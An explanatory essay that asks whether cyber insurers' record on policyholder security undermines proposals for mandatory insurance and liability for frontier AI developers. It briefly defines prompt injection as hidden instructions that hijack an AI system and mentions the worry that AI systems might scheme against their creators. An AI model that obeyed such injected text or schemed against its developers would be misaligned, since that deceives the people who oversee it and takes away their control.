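# Does cyber insurance's weak security record undercut insurance as a way to govern AI risk?

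## How could insurance make a risky company safer?

Regulation by insurance is the idea that insurers reduce harm by pricing, inspecting and setting conditions on what their policyholders do. Scholars have debated it for drivers, doctors, gun owners and polluters, and now for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance start-up, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that a carefully designed insurance requirement could push frontier AI developers to take more care. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, answer that US officials once had the same hope for cyber insurance, which pays for losses from computer breaches, and that it did little for policyholders' security. How much weight that objection should carry depends on how insurance could reduce harm.

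Under an insurance policy, a company pays a fixed sum each year, the premium, and the insurer pays for certain losses if they happen. The premium has to exceed the average loss because the insurer must also pay for staff and capital, but many buyers prefer a small certain cost to a rare ruinous one. The insurer can bear a ruinous loss because it has sold policies to many companies, and most of them have no large loss in a given year. This stops working for a correlated loss, when one cause hits many policyholders at the same time. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as sales it misses while its network is down. Third-party cover pays what the policyholder owes to others, such as customers whose data leaked. Exclusions are terms that remove a kind of loss from cover.

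Covering a company's losses doesn't by itself make the company safer, and economists usually worry that it makes the company less safe. A policyholder has less reason to prevent a loss when someone else will pay for it, a problem known as moral hazard.

### What an insurer can do about it

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) list the ways insurers get policyholders to reduce risk. The first is underwriting, in which the insurer assesses an applicant and decides whether to offer cover, at what price and on what terms. Careful applicants can get a lower premium. Car insurers, for example, often took 20% off for owners who fitted an anti-theft transmitter, according to the version of the article that Ben-Shahar and Logue wrote for the Cato Institute. A deductible makes the policyholder pay the first part of any loss. Insurers can also refuse cover unless the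 applicant takes a precaution, such as installing sprinklers. They inspect policyholders and advise them on safety. Pollution insurers, for instance, send engineers to see how a landfill handles its waste. Insurers also pool money for safety research that no single customer would fund.

The last tool is to refuse a claim from a customer who lied on the application. This saves the insurer money because it can take most answers on trust and investigate only the customers who later file a claim, rather than check every application. Customers still have a reason to be truthful, since lying could lose them their cover. But an unscrupulous insurer could write vague questions to make claims easier to refuse, a risk that Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge and would leave to the courts.

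Insurers have two reasons to make their customers safer. After the sale, an insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for each loss a customer avoids. Before the sale, an insurer that knows a cheap way to cut losses can require it, charge less and win customers from its rivals.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. A firm faces a 4% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $5 million, so its expected loss is $200,000 a year. It could buy a security control, a measure that makes a breach less likely or less costly, such as multi-factor authentication or offline backups. The control in this example costs $60,000 a year and halves the chance of a breach, to 2%.

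| Arrangement | What the control saves the firm each year | After paying $60,000 for it | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 | $40,000 better off | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | $60,000 worse off | No |
| Full cover, $10,000 discount for the control | $10,000 | $50,000 worse off | No |
| $1 million deductible, flat premium | $20,000 | $40,000 worse off | No |
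| Full cover, $100,000 discount for the control | $100,000 | $40,000 better off | Yes |
| Full cover, only with the control | Access to the policy | Depends on how much it wants cover | Yes, if it wants the policy |

The $1 million deductible gives the firm little reason to adopt the control, because the control lowers the chance of paying it by only two percentage points, which is worth $20,000. For a deductible alone to persuade the firm, the insurer would have to set it above $3 million, and the firm would then be bearing most of the breach's cost itself. The $100,000 discount does persuade the firm, and the insurer can afford it because the control reduces expected claims by the same amount.

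The flat premium can be profitable for the insurer even if it leads to more breaches. Suppose the insurer charges $250,000 and expects to pay out $200,000, a loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) of 80%. The firm gets its money after a breach, but breaches happen twice as often as they would have without the policy. Whether insurers make money, whether victims get paid and whether harm falls are separate questions, and a good answer to one is little evidence about the others.

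### Better than no insurance at all?

Even the arrangements that work in the table only lead the firm to buy the control it would have bought uninsured. This is the sceptics' main argument. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) lists among the dissenters the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who in 2022 set out the limits of what they call the "regulation thesis". As Trout summarises the objection, most of what insurers do to improve safety makes up for a problem that insurance created.

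Insurance can do better than that only if the firm was taking too little care beforehand. Suppose the firm in the example has only $2 million in assets, and the $5 million is damages it would owe to its customers. Without insurance, it can lose no more than its $2 million, so the control saves it 2% of that, or $40,000. That is less than the control's price, so the firm does not buy it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, because it cannot pay the full damages a court could order, and the threat of a lawsuit therefore deters it too little. If the firm must instead carry the full $5 million of cover, at a premium that tracks its risk, the control takes $100,000 off the premium. The firm then buys the control, and breaches fall to half of what they would be without insurance. The firm is unlikely to buy full cover unless someone requires it, because the cover and the control together cost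 at least $160,000 a year and save the firm from an expected loss of only $80,000.

Insurance can also improve safety where companies lack information. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that a company knows which precautions it has taken but often has no idea how much they reduce its risk, while an insurer with thousands of claims on file may know. Insurance can help with spillovers too, where a precaution protects people who don't pay for it. A fire-resistant house protects the neighbours as well as its owner, and an insurer covering the whole street gains from every house that does not burn.

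Advocates most readily cite car insurance as a success. American car insurers wholly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new models and publishes ratings that steer buyers towards safer cars and manufacturers towards safer designs. Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout credits this work with contributing to the 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century, but it is hard to say how much it contributed, because cars, roads and traffic law also changed in other ways.

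Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a more precise measurement, from a study of fuel storage tanks. A change of law moved tank owners from government clean-up funds to private insurers, who charged according to risk, and accidents fell by more than 20%. In Michigan alone, the change prevented an estimated 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved an estimated $400 million in clean-up costs. This is good evidence that cover priced by risk prevents more accidents than cover that ignores risk, which is the difference between the $100,000 discount and the flat premium in the table. It does not show that an insured owner takes more care than an uninsured one, because both groups had cover.

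In wildfire country, by contrast, home insurance has given homeowners little reason to make their properties safer. *Collective Coverage* (Schwarcz 2026) reports that in August 2023 only 14 of the 102 regulated home insurers in California gave discounts for making a property more fire-resistant, although several studies suggest that thinning forests and burning undergrowth across whole communities could cut insurers' losses by 40 to 60% in many regions. A 2022 California rule requires insurers to give such discounts, but independent assessments found them too small to change what homeowners do, as in the $10,000 row of the table.

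Part of Schwarcz's explanation is particular to households, which misread their policies and lack cash for repairs. Another part, that policies last only a year, also applies to companies. If the control in the example were a one-time $180,000 purchase that lasted three years, it would still cost $60,000 a year, but an insurer that paid for it would recover only $100,000 before the customer could leave.

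Ben-Shahar and Logue wrote that the profit motive is no panacea, and they never claimed that insurers always outperform regulators. The two camps agree that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but disagree about how often the necessary conditions, of which there are at least five, occur together.

1. **The loss falls on the policyholder.** If customers bear $3 million of the $5 million breach and cannot sue for it, the control is worth $40,000 to the firm, and an insurer covering the firm has no reason to offer a bigger discount than that.
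2. **The policy covers the loss.** An insurer gains nothing from preventing a loss it has excluded.
3. **The insurer can observe the risk.** If a firm can claim the discount by ticking a box, firms without the control will tick it too, and the insurer will soon stop offering the discount.
4. **The insurer knows which measures work.** Suppose it believes that the control lowers the chance of a breach only from 4% to 3.8%. The discount it can justify is then $10,000, and the firm does not buy.
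5. **Competition lets the insurer insist.** In a soft market, when insurers compete on low prices and loose terms, a rival may offer the same policy at the same price without the condition, and the firm saves $60,000 by switching. In a hard market, when cover is scarce, dear and strict, it may have nowhere else to go.

Competition among insurers can therefore either strengthen or weaken safety requirements. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect it to reward the insurer that finds a cheap safety measure, and it does when the measure visibly lowers claims. When nobody can tell whether the measure works, customers choose the insurer that requires fewer safety measures.

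### Why officials expected it of cyber insurance

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought together 60 insurers, corporate risk managers, security experts, academics, infrastructure operators and officials to discuss what was holding the cyber insurance market back. The department's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012) explains the interest by citing a Commerce Department task force, which in 2011 had described cyber insurance as a potentially "effective, market-driven way of increasing cybersecurity". According to the task force, insurance would spread the use of preventive measures, tie premiums to how well a company protected itself, and limit the damage after an attack.

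Tyler Moore, a computer scientist at Southern Methodist University, told the meeting that a bigger market might also push insurers to find out which measures worked, so they could reward those. As Schwarcz and Wolff retell the thinking of the time, insurers seemed better placed to do this than a government agency because they had the claims records, could offer discounts, and rewrote their policies every year, while a single regulation could take many years to pass.

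Fire was the model for this approach. Jason Averill, who led fire safety engineering at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, described how American fire deaths, injuries and property losses had fallen since 1980. He credited practices developed by fire-prevention professionals, such as sprinklers, alarms and stricter building codes, and the years of statistics behind them, which included details such as the first item to ignite in each fire. Insurers used the same statistics to write and price their policies. But Averill was cautious about comparing fire with hacking. Fire is mostly a matter of physics, so past fires are a decent guide to future ones. Arson, the closest equivalent to hacking, made up about 7% of fires, and most arsonists were unsophisticated juveniles, whereas hackers were usually skilled and kept changing their methods.

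Others in the room raised problems that match the conditions above quite closely. Insurers had good figures on data breaches, because state laws made companies disclose them, but very little on anything else. There was no agreed set of security standards for comparing applicants. First-party cover was rare and expensive, and many companies wrongly believed their ordinary policies already covered most cyber losses. Some insurers stayed out of the market for fear of a "cyber hurricane", a correlated loss that would arrive before they had built up reserves. Moore thought this was the biggest obstacle, because so many companies ran on the same few computer platforms.

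The department took these as reasons to help the market grow, and it held further sessions until 2014. One idea from those sessions was a shared, anonymous database of cyber incidents, from which insurers could learn what worked. In December 2020, the *Cybersecurity Insurance* page of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, still described a robust insurance market as a way to reduce the number of successful attacks. CISA was also still exploring whether the database was feasible.

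## Have cyber insurers improved their policyholders' security?

Cyber insurance policies often include services to help prevent a breach, such as staff training, document templates, scans for weak points and a few hours with a security consultant. They also give customers access to lawyers, forensic investigators and publicists after a breach. Talesh (2025), in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, found that customers mostly ignore the preventive services but readily use the help offered after a breach.

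In a 2018 article, Shauhin Talesh, a professor of law and sociology at the University of California, Irvine, called insurers "compliance managers" for businesses. The article was mainly about the help insurers give after a breach, so the phrase doesn't mean that they were keeping companies secure. Woods and Moore pointed out in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* (2020) that the article also left open how valuable that help was. The 2025 book goes further, calling insurers largely symbolic regulators because their preventive services reassure the public and the buyer but do little for security.

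The book draws on material that Talesh gathered between 2016 and 2022, sometimes with collaborators, including 70 interviews with underwriters, brokers, risk managers, lawyers and security specialists, notes from eight national industry conferences, 60 application forms and 26 policies. More than one risk manager told Talesh that fewer than 10% of buyers used the preventive services, and a former broker and underwriter gave the same figure, but these are estimates rather than counts.

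Some buyers didn't use insurers' security services because they feared the insurer would use a consultant's findings against them when they made a claim. Others thought the services were generic, and one security expert said this was because nobody can fit $120,000 of security work into a policy that sells for $20,000. Many large companies already had better tools.

Insurers could have made the services a condition of cover, but they told Talesh that customers would go to a less demanding rival. One broker said insurers dropped questions from their application forms as new competitors arrived. A former chief information security officer recalled a renewal form with about forty questions. A colleague had answered yes to them the year before without knowing whether the answers were true. The officer changed some answers to no and warned the finance chief that the premium would probably rise.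 The insurer renewed at a lower premium and never asked about the changes.

Nearly all the dated interviews in Talesh's chapter on these services took place in 2019, when cover was cheap and easy to get. The book is therefore better evidence about that period than about what insurers did after ransomware had cost them money.

### What insurers asked and what they rewarded

Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore later interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market to find out whether insurers were improving security as officials had hoped. They compared the underwriters' answers with the few empirical studies available and found that insurers assessed applicants, but not in much depth, and gave them little reason to improve their security.

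The most useful numbers come from a 2019 study by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, which Woods and Moore summarise. American insurers file their policies and pricing formulas with regulators, and Romanosky's team analysed 235 of these filings. Of the pricing formulas, 45% took no account of the applicant's information security, so they produced the flat premium of the earlier breach example. The application forms included only basic questions about technical infrastructure, and the policies barely changed between 2007 and 2017.

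More than half of the formulas considered security, but they did not necessarily reward particular improvements. The Lloyd's underwriters gave discounts for a good overall impression and could not say what any single control was worth. One said that keeping good system logs would not earn a customer even 10% off. Brokers further weakened the incentive to improve security by steering applicants towards the insurers with the least demanding forms. Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain little by negotiating a cheaper policy with stricter conditions.

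Woods and Moore doubt that discounts would improve security much, even in a better market. A policy covers only some of the losses from a breach, so a security control usually saves the customer more than it saves the insurer, and a company that would benefit from buying the control should already have it. They compare security discounts to student discounts on cinema tickets, which wouldn't be expected to persuade people to go to university. They make an exception for precautions that also protect an insurer's other customers, but none of the nine underwriters mentioned it.

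Once an insurer had sold a policy, it paid little attention to the customer's security. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse et al., 2020) found that insurers collected little or no information between the sale and the renewal, typically a year later. Some asked only whether the company had changed its business or made a claim. Talesh also found that none of the 26 policies gave customers an incentive to comply with privacy law, and only one excluded deliberate violations.

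MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) similarly concluded that most of the market had used neither financial incentives nor security obligations to improve policyholders' security practices. Their paper, *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

The reasons companies first bought cyber insurance may be part of the explanation. Josephine Wolff's history of the market, *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022), draws on lawsuits, policies, government records and press coverage. According to Talesh's summary, Wolff shows that cyber insurance, unlike fire or flood insurance, does not cover one coherent kind of threat or damage. Early buyers wanted protection against privacy breaches and the resulting liability more than against a shutdown of their operations. This may help explain why lawyers came to run breach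 responses.

### Why insurers learned little from breaches

A forensic report sets out how the attackers got in and what would have stopped them. It is the closest thing in computer security to a detailed fire record. *Lessons Lost* (2023), by Woods, Böhme, Schwarcz and Wolff, found that insurers seldom see these reports. The team interviewed 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders and 16 people from the insurance industry, and asked practitioners to correct its findings. Schwarcz and Wolff later argued against relying on insurance for AI.

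A company that discovers a breach calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically runs. The law firm recommends an investigator from the insurer's approved list and often hires the investigator itself. It does the hiring because people who sue an American company can demand its internal documents, and a report is more likely to stay confidential if the investigator wrote it to help a lawyer give legal advice.

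Courts do not always accept that argument, so many lawyers preferred to have no report. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases produced a written report before a ruling about a breach at the bank Capital One, and fewer than 25% did afterward. An investigator described a long dispute with a lawyer over whether a report could say that a server was vulnerable. One of the largest American cyber insurers received a forensic report in fewer than 5% of its claims.

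Most insurers went along with this because a document that helps someone sue the customer can also cost the insurer money. A minority of underwriters objected strongly that they could not learn which controls worked, and so which ones justified a discount. The market was also concentrated. One law firm was on the approved lists of about 80% of the insurers in the sample, so its habits could spread widely.

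Woods and colleagues credit insurers for the incident response itself. A small company with no plan gets a team that has worked together before, typically at 30% below market rates. But the study did not measure whether the lack of written reports made companies less secure, and the lawyers and investigators disagreed about whether it did. Most of the lawyers thought clients acted just as readily on spoken advice, while investigators said a written report helped security staff get funding from their employers.

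### What changed after the ransomware losses

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. From about 2018 the gangs became more specialised, and in 2019 some turned to larger companies. MacColl and colleagues cite a ransomware response firm's figures, in which the average payment rose from $84,116 in the last quarter of 2019 to $220,298 in the first quarter of 2021. In 2021 CNA Financial, which sells cyber insurance, paid a $40 million ransom. Tanium's *ransomware is battering the cyber insurance industry* quotes an estimate by the rating agency Fitch that the volume of cyber claims doubled each year for three years. Tanium sells security software and has an interest in alarming figures, but nobody disputes that insurers lost heavily.

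Insurers responded by raising premiums, restricting cover and asking harder questions. For *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues (2023) conducted 65 interviews between September 2021 and February 2022, while these changes were happening. All ten underwriters and all five brokers in the study agreed that insurers' willingness to cover a company now depended much more closely on its security.

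Two controls had become close to compulsory. One was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. The other was a regularly updated backup stored away from the company's main systems, so that the company could restore its data without paying a ransom. Only very small businesses, and some small ones in low-risk industries, could usually get ransomware cover without these controls. Some insurers rejected applicants and told them what to fix, and one underwriter said customers were coming back two or three months later with the controls in place. Others sold the policy at once but made cover conditional on the customer installing the missing control within 30 or 60 days.

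Insurers also began to check some answers themselves, using external scans of the parts of a company's network that anyone on the internet can reach. One underwriter refused any new applicant with an exposed remote-desktop connection, a common way in for ransomware gangs, until the insurer had confirmed that it was closed. Some insurers kept scanning after selling a policy. When a serious flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software came to light in 2021, one of them found 750 customers with the flaw and contacted them. Its underwriter said that only five or six still had it within a couple of weeks. This is the closest example in these studies to what officials had hoped for in 2012, although it is one insurer's account of its own work.

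The hard market also changed what brokers did. Commissions had once rewarded brokers for finding a lenient insurer, but a broker earns nothing if no insurer will sell the client a policy. Brokers therefore started checking clients' security before approaching insurers, and some set up consulting teams to help clients meet the requirements.

In *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, Woods (2023) tries to explain why this took a crisis. He argues that for two decades the market rewarded insurers who sold cover without understanding the risk. Applicants and brokers looked for the lowest prices and the loosest security standards, so insurers with expertise could not use it without losing business. Ransomware made it expensive to insure without understanding the risk, and gave better-informed insurers room to price risk and push customers towards better security. Woods has worked for Coalition,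 the kind of specialist cyber insurer that stands to gain if he is right, but his own earlier research supplies much of the evidence that insurers had done little to improve security.

In RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* (2023), Shortland, Keatinge and MacColl compared cyber insurance with kidnap insurance. Kidnap insurers keep ransoms down by controlling negotiations and following shared norms, whereas cyber insurers had struggled to agree even on minimum security standards. They still concluded that the hard market had probably made some cyber insurance customers more careful.

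### Did the new requirements reduce harm?

The interviews are good evidence that insurers got companies to install controls. MacColl and colleagues could not say definitively in 2023 whether those controls then prevented ransomware attacks. One underwriter told them that about ten measures stop 80 to 90% of ransomware. An executive at a specialist insurer said that the firm's data did not clearly show that multi-factor authentication made a big difference. Both statements could be true, since ten controls together may stop attacks that one alone would not, but the study gives no data for either.

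Insurers' requirements match the advice of the British and American governments, so it would be surprising if they had no effect. Poor measurement may also hide some of their effect. When an insurer's form asks about multi-factor authentication, a company that uses it on a single system can answer yes, just like one that uses it everywhere. Outside scans can't detect most internal settings. If insurers count both companies as protected, multi-factor authentication will look less effective in their claims records than it is.

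Insurers' profits are weak evidence that their policyholders' security has improved. If the insurer in the earlier example doubles its premium and nothing else changes, its loss ratio falls from 80% to 40%, even though there are as many breaches as before. An insurer can also improve its results by turning away companies with weak security. A rejected company may fix its problems and become safer, but if it gives up on insurance instead, it remains just as exposed and has no insurer to pay for its losses.

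None of these studies compares insured companies with similar uninsured ones, which would be a better test. Simply comparing breach rates would mislead. Insurers now refuse many of the companies most likely to suffer a breach, so the insured group would look safer even if insurance had changed nobody's behaviour. Researchers would need to compare companies that had the same size, industry and level of security before some of them bought cover. They could, for example, follow applicants that narrowly passed an insurer's requirements and those that narrowly failed.

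Insurance could also do harm by making victims more willing to pay ransoms, which would finance attacks on others. The evidence for this is mostly opinion. Cartwright, Cartwright and MacColl (2023), in *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, found people divided on whether insured victims are more or less likely to pay. In their model, either view can be right, depending on how badly the attack disrupts the business and whether the criminals have stolen sensitive data. MacColl and colleagues found no compelling evidence that insured victims are much more likely to pay, but they did find evidence that attackers who steal a copy of the victim's policy use it to demand more.

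Any benefit also depends on who can buy cover. Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place* that insurance can at best reduce the ransomware threat for organisations able to get it, and that a hard market does not increase their number. Small companies probably have the most to gain, since they tend to start with the weakest security, but they may also find insurers' requirements hardest to meet.

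Prices then fell through 2025 and 2026, which tests Woods's argument. If insurers could insist on controls only because customers could not get cover elsewhere, they should demand less as cover gets cheaper. The RUSI interviews ended in February 2022, too early to show whether this happened, but even then several insurers said they would rather keep clients and build market share than make claims payments depend on strict security terms. Scanning may survive more easily, because it requires little of customers until it finds a problem. Companies that have already installed multi-factor authentication also have little reason to remove it when an insurer stops requiring it. In a soft market, insurers would find it harder to press customers to adopt the next control once attackers have found a way around multi-factor authentication.

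## Would liability and mandatory insurance for frontier AI fail in the same way?

Companies that face a new kind of lawsuit usually buy insurance against it. A law that made AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause would therefore give insurers a say in how developers behave. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to use that influence no better than they did in computer security. Trout has replied, conceding several points. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from a larger market for AI insurance, but finished the research before joining and without the company's money.

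### Where AI might repeat the cyber record

Insurers would start with very few records of past losses, as cyber insurers did for everything except data breaches. Companies can keep many AI failures secret. The public record consists mainly of voluntary reports and lawsuits, so it overrepresents harms that nobody could hide. Some harms may never enter it, because if an attacker uses a chatbot to write malicious software, for example, the victim and its insurer may never find out that the attacker used AI.

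Trout replies that every new risk lacks a loss record, and that AI has an advantage over early nuclear power because testers can cheaply attack a working AI system and see how it fails. An insurer could learn far more from such testing, known as red-teaming, than from the questionnaires that cyber insurers relied on. But red-teaming measures only how a system behaves when a tester provokes it. To set a premium, an insurer also needs to know how often people will provoke it in ordinary use and what each failure will cost. It can estimate both for a shop's chatbot that quotes wrong prices. If tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the insurer still doesn't know how many people will try to make one or how many people an attack would kill.

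AI risks also change quickly. Schwarcz and Wolff suggest that AI might be easier to insure in one respect, because hackers adapt to defences, whereas many AI failures are accidents. They think the speed of development cancels most of this advantage, since past accidents involved older models. Trout accepts that this speed is a serious worry, and that AI systems might themselves become adversaries if they schemed against their creators. Trout proposes that insurers monitor developers throughout the policy, as cyber insurers now do with their scans. But an outside scan can't show how a developer trains a model or uses it internally, so the insurer would depend on what the developer agreed to show.

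If insurers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will probably do what cyber insurers did and base premiums on revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that such premiums may keep insurers solvent, but the premiums would give developers no reason to spend money on safety. Trout answers with economists' distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A driver whose premium depends only on mileage can lower it by driving less, but not by driving more carefully. Similarly, a developer whose premium rose with the scale of its business would pay more as it expanded, and Trout thinks competition is making developers expand too fast.

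This is much weaker than the claim that insurers make companies safer. The premium would work like a tax on growth, and careful developers would pay it equally with careless ones. It might also miss the most dangerous activity, because a developer can train a more capable model, or give a model more freedom inside the company, before earning anything from it.

Trout defends crude pricing by pointing out that cyber insurers' loss ratio was only 32.4% in 2017, despite the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, but acknowledges that a good overall ratio is weak evidence that insurers priced each customer well. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in America. Abraham can expect that growth and still doubt that insurers do much to reduce harm.

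An insurer can require a safeguard without pricing it. Trout suggests making cover conditional on protective measures, such as defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an AI system that reads it. Cyber insurers spread multi-factor authentication in much this way, but they were following advice that governments already gave, and their customers couldn't easily get cover elsewhere. For AI, Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits, testing and transparency. An insurer that picked the wrong conditions could lead developers to spend money on precautions that look good in court but do little to reduce risk.

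The two sides come closest to agreeing about lawyers. Lawyers for hacked companies often kept forensic findings out of writing, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to find similar ways to reduce liability without reducing harm. Trout agrees that this happens and thinks only a change in the law would stop it. One such change is strict liability, which requires defendants to pay for harm they cause even if they weren't careless. A developer that has to pay either way gains less by hiding its carelessness, so its insurer has more reason to pay for prevention.

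Trout's example is workers' compensation, which began making American employers pay for workplace injuries in the 1910s. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Insurers' safety engineers contributed to the fall, but industrial machinery was improving anyway, and the figure doesn't show how much was due to the engineers. Under strict liability, lawyers could also still dispute whether the AI system caused the harm.

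Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that the law should make developers report incidents and carry out audits and tests, because insurers are unlikely to demand them. They regret that Congress waited until 2022 to require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, a decade after the Homeland Security workshop. They make an exception for narrower risks. Self-driving cars crash in public, and may do so often enough for insurers to build reliable statistics. A few insurers have also for years guaranteed the performance of particular AI tools.

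They admit that regulators would have as much trouble as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. Mandatory reporting is therefore the strongest part of their alternative, since it is useful before anyone knows which safeguards work. It would also help insurers, which is why the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes a federal AI incident database in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

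### A mandate for a few developers

Trout doesn't expect an ordinary insurance market to make frontier AI much safer either, and proposes a mandate instead. Trout first argues that developers now take too little care. They are racing for market share, and a developer that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, but that company would bear only part of that damage. The worst disasters would bankrupt whoever caused them. Trout also thinks that young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect rare dangers. If this is right, developers resemble the firm with $2 million in assets in the earlier example, and insurance could do more than offset the moral hazard it creates.

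Much depends on how lawmakers write the mandate. Trout compares a version likely to achieve little with a narrower one.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, many of them small and frequent | Named catastrophes, such as biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure |
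| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude catastrophes | Insurers can't exclude the named risks |
| Who can provide it | Any insurer, including a captive | Financially strong insurers, but no captives |

A captive is an insurer owned by the company it insures. Google and Microsoft already have them. If captives counted toward an insurance requirement, a big developer could meet it by moving money within its own group, and no independent insurer would examine its work.

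Trout expects that under the broad mandate, insurers would sell small policies and learn about the risk from claims, as cyber insurers did. An insurer that could lose $2 billion in one event would have to study the risk beforehand instead of waiting for claims.

Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such a policy. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10% of the limit each year. A typical cyber policy costs 0.05 to 0.5% of its limit. Trout also estimates that the supply would probably fail much beyond $500 million. Even at 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year.

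Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Members would help pay for one another's disasters, which would give them a reason to watch one another, and they could lend the mutual their engineers. If they failed to form one, the government could make insurers pool their money in a joint underwriting association, which would charge more. Either body would probably be the only seller, so a developer could not escape a demanding insurer by switching to a lenient one, as cyber customers did in the soft market.

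The mandate would do less to reduce insurers' ignorance. A mutual insurer would rely on the expertise of the companies it was meant to check, and those companies, as its members, would all want low premiums. As a safeguard, Trout proposes requiring a high financial-strength rating from an outside agency, but the agency would have to judge the same unfamiliar risks.

Trout also points out a danger in having only one insurer. Courts often decide whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so a sole insurer could hold down claims by keeping the whole industry's standards low. This is another reason Trout favours strict liability, under which the insurer pays even if every developer is equally careless.

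Two billion dollars would cover only a small part of the worst losses. Trout cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. For risks that no insurer could bear, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay for compulsory government cover. The government would set each developer's fee by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, and scoring their answers with a method designed to reward honesty.

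### Insurers in place of auditors

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, supports mandatory insurance for a different reason. Several recent bills would have frontier developers hire licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares these auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were under pressure to be lenient because the sellers of securities chose and paid them. By contrast, an insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay the resulting claims. Weil models his approach on Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment.

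Weil would set a minimum amount of cover and let insurers judge which models are safe. Insurers could base premiums on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely a developer offers its models, and charge extra for systems that are hard to evaluate. A new training run would trigger a fresh assessment, as would a public release of a model's weights, which lets anyone run the model.

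All this depends on liability. Weil and Arnold warned in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance probably won't work without liability.

The cyber record counts against Weil's comparison of insurers with auditors. Cyber insurers also had their own money at stake, yet for years their customers found lenient ones. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is necessary but not sufficient, and asks for adequate capital and for policies that leave developers with part of each loss. Neither would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient insurer. Such an insurer eventually pays for ordinary losses, which is an advantage over an auditor, but it could underprice the risk of a rare catastrophe for decades without noticing.

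Weil concedes that for the most extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than an auditor, since the loss would bankrupt the insurer too. Weil would keep public oversight of those risks, make insurers disclose their assessments, and have courts award punitive damages after near misses. Weil also expects precautions against ordinary losses, such as protecting models from theft and monitoring AI agents, to make catastrophes less likely. That is plausible for these two precautions, but less so for research into a danger that has never produced a claim.

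Strict liability could also be expensive. Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who leads work on AI liability at the American Law Institute, objects to imposing it on AI sellers in general. His *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) points out that many injured people already have health insurance. If sellers must insure against the same injuries, customers pay for cover twice, in their health premiums and in the price of the product. People could end up worse off even if there were fewer accidents. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* makes a counterargument for some physical injuries. Health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so customers have no financial reason to choose safer ones.

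Geistfeld's objection is weaker against liability for catastrophes alone, because such liability would add little to the price of everyday products. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm on the scale of 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Its key provisions don't require developers to carry insurance, so they could still be unable to pay the damages they owe.

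### Is nuclear power a better precedent?

Nuclear power is Trout's main counterexample to cyber insurance. American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act settled who would be liable for an accident, required operators to carry insurance and had the government cover losses above a limit. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what it finds. The scores it gives plants tend to agree with the federal regulator's reports, which suggests it can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

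The pool also seems to have judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated one in every 20,000. Researchers later found that the insurers' figure was closer to the actual accident record. Insurers add a margin to their premiums when they are unsure, so their accuracy may partly reflect caution rather than knowledge, though caution may be what the public needs from insurers when a technology is new.

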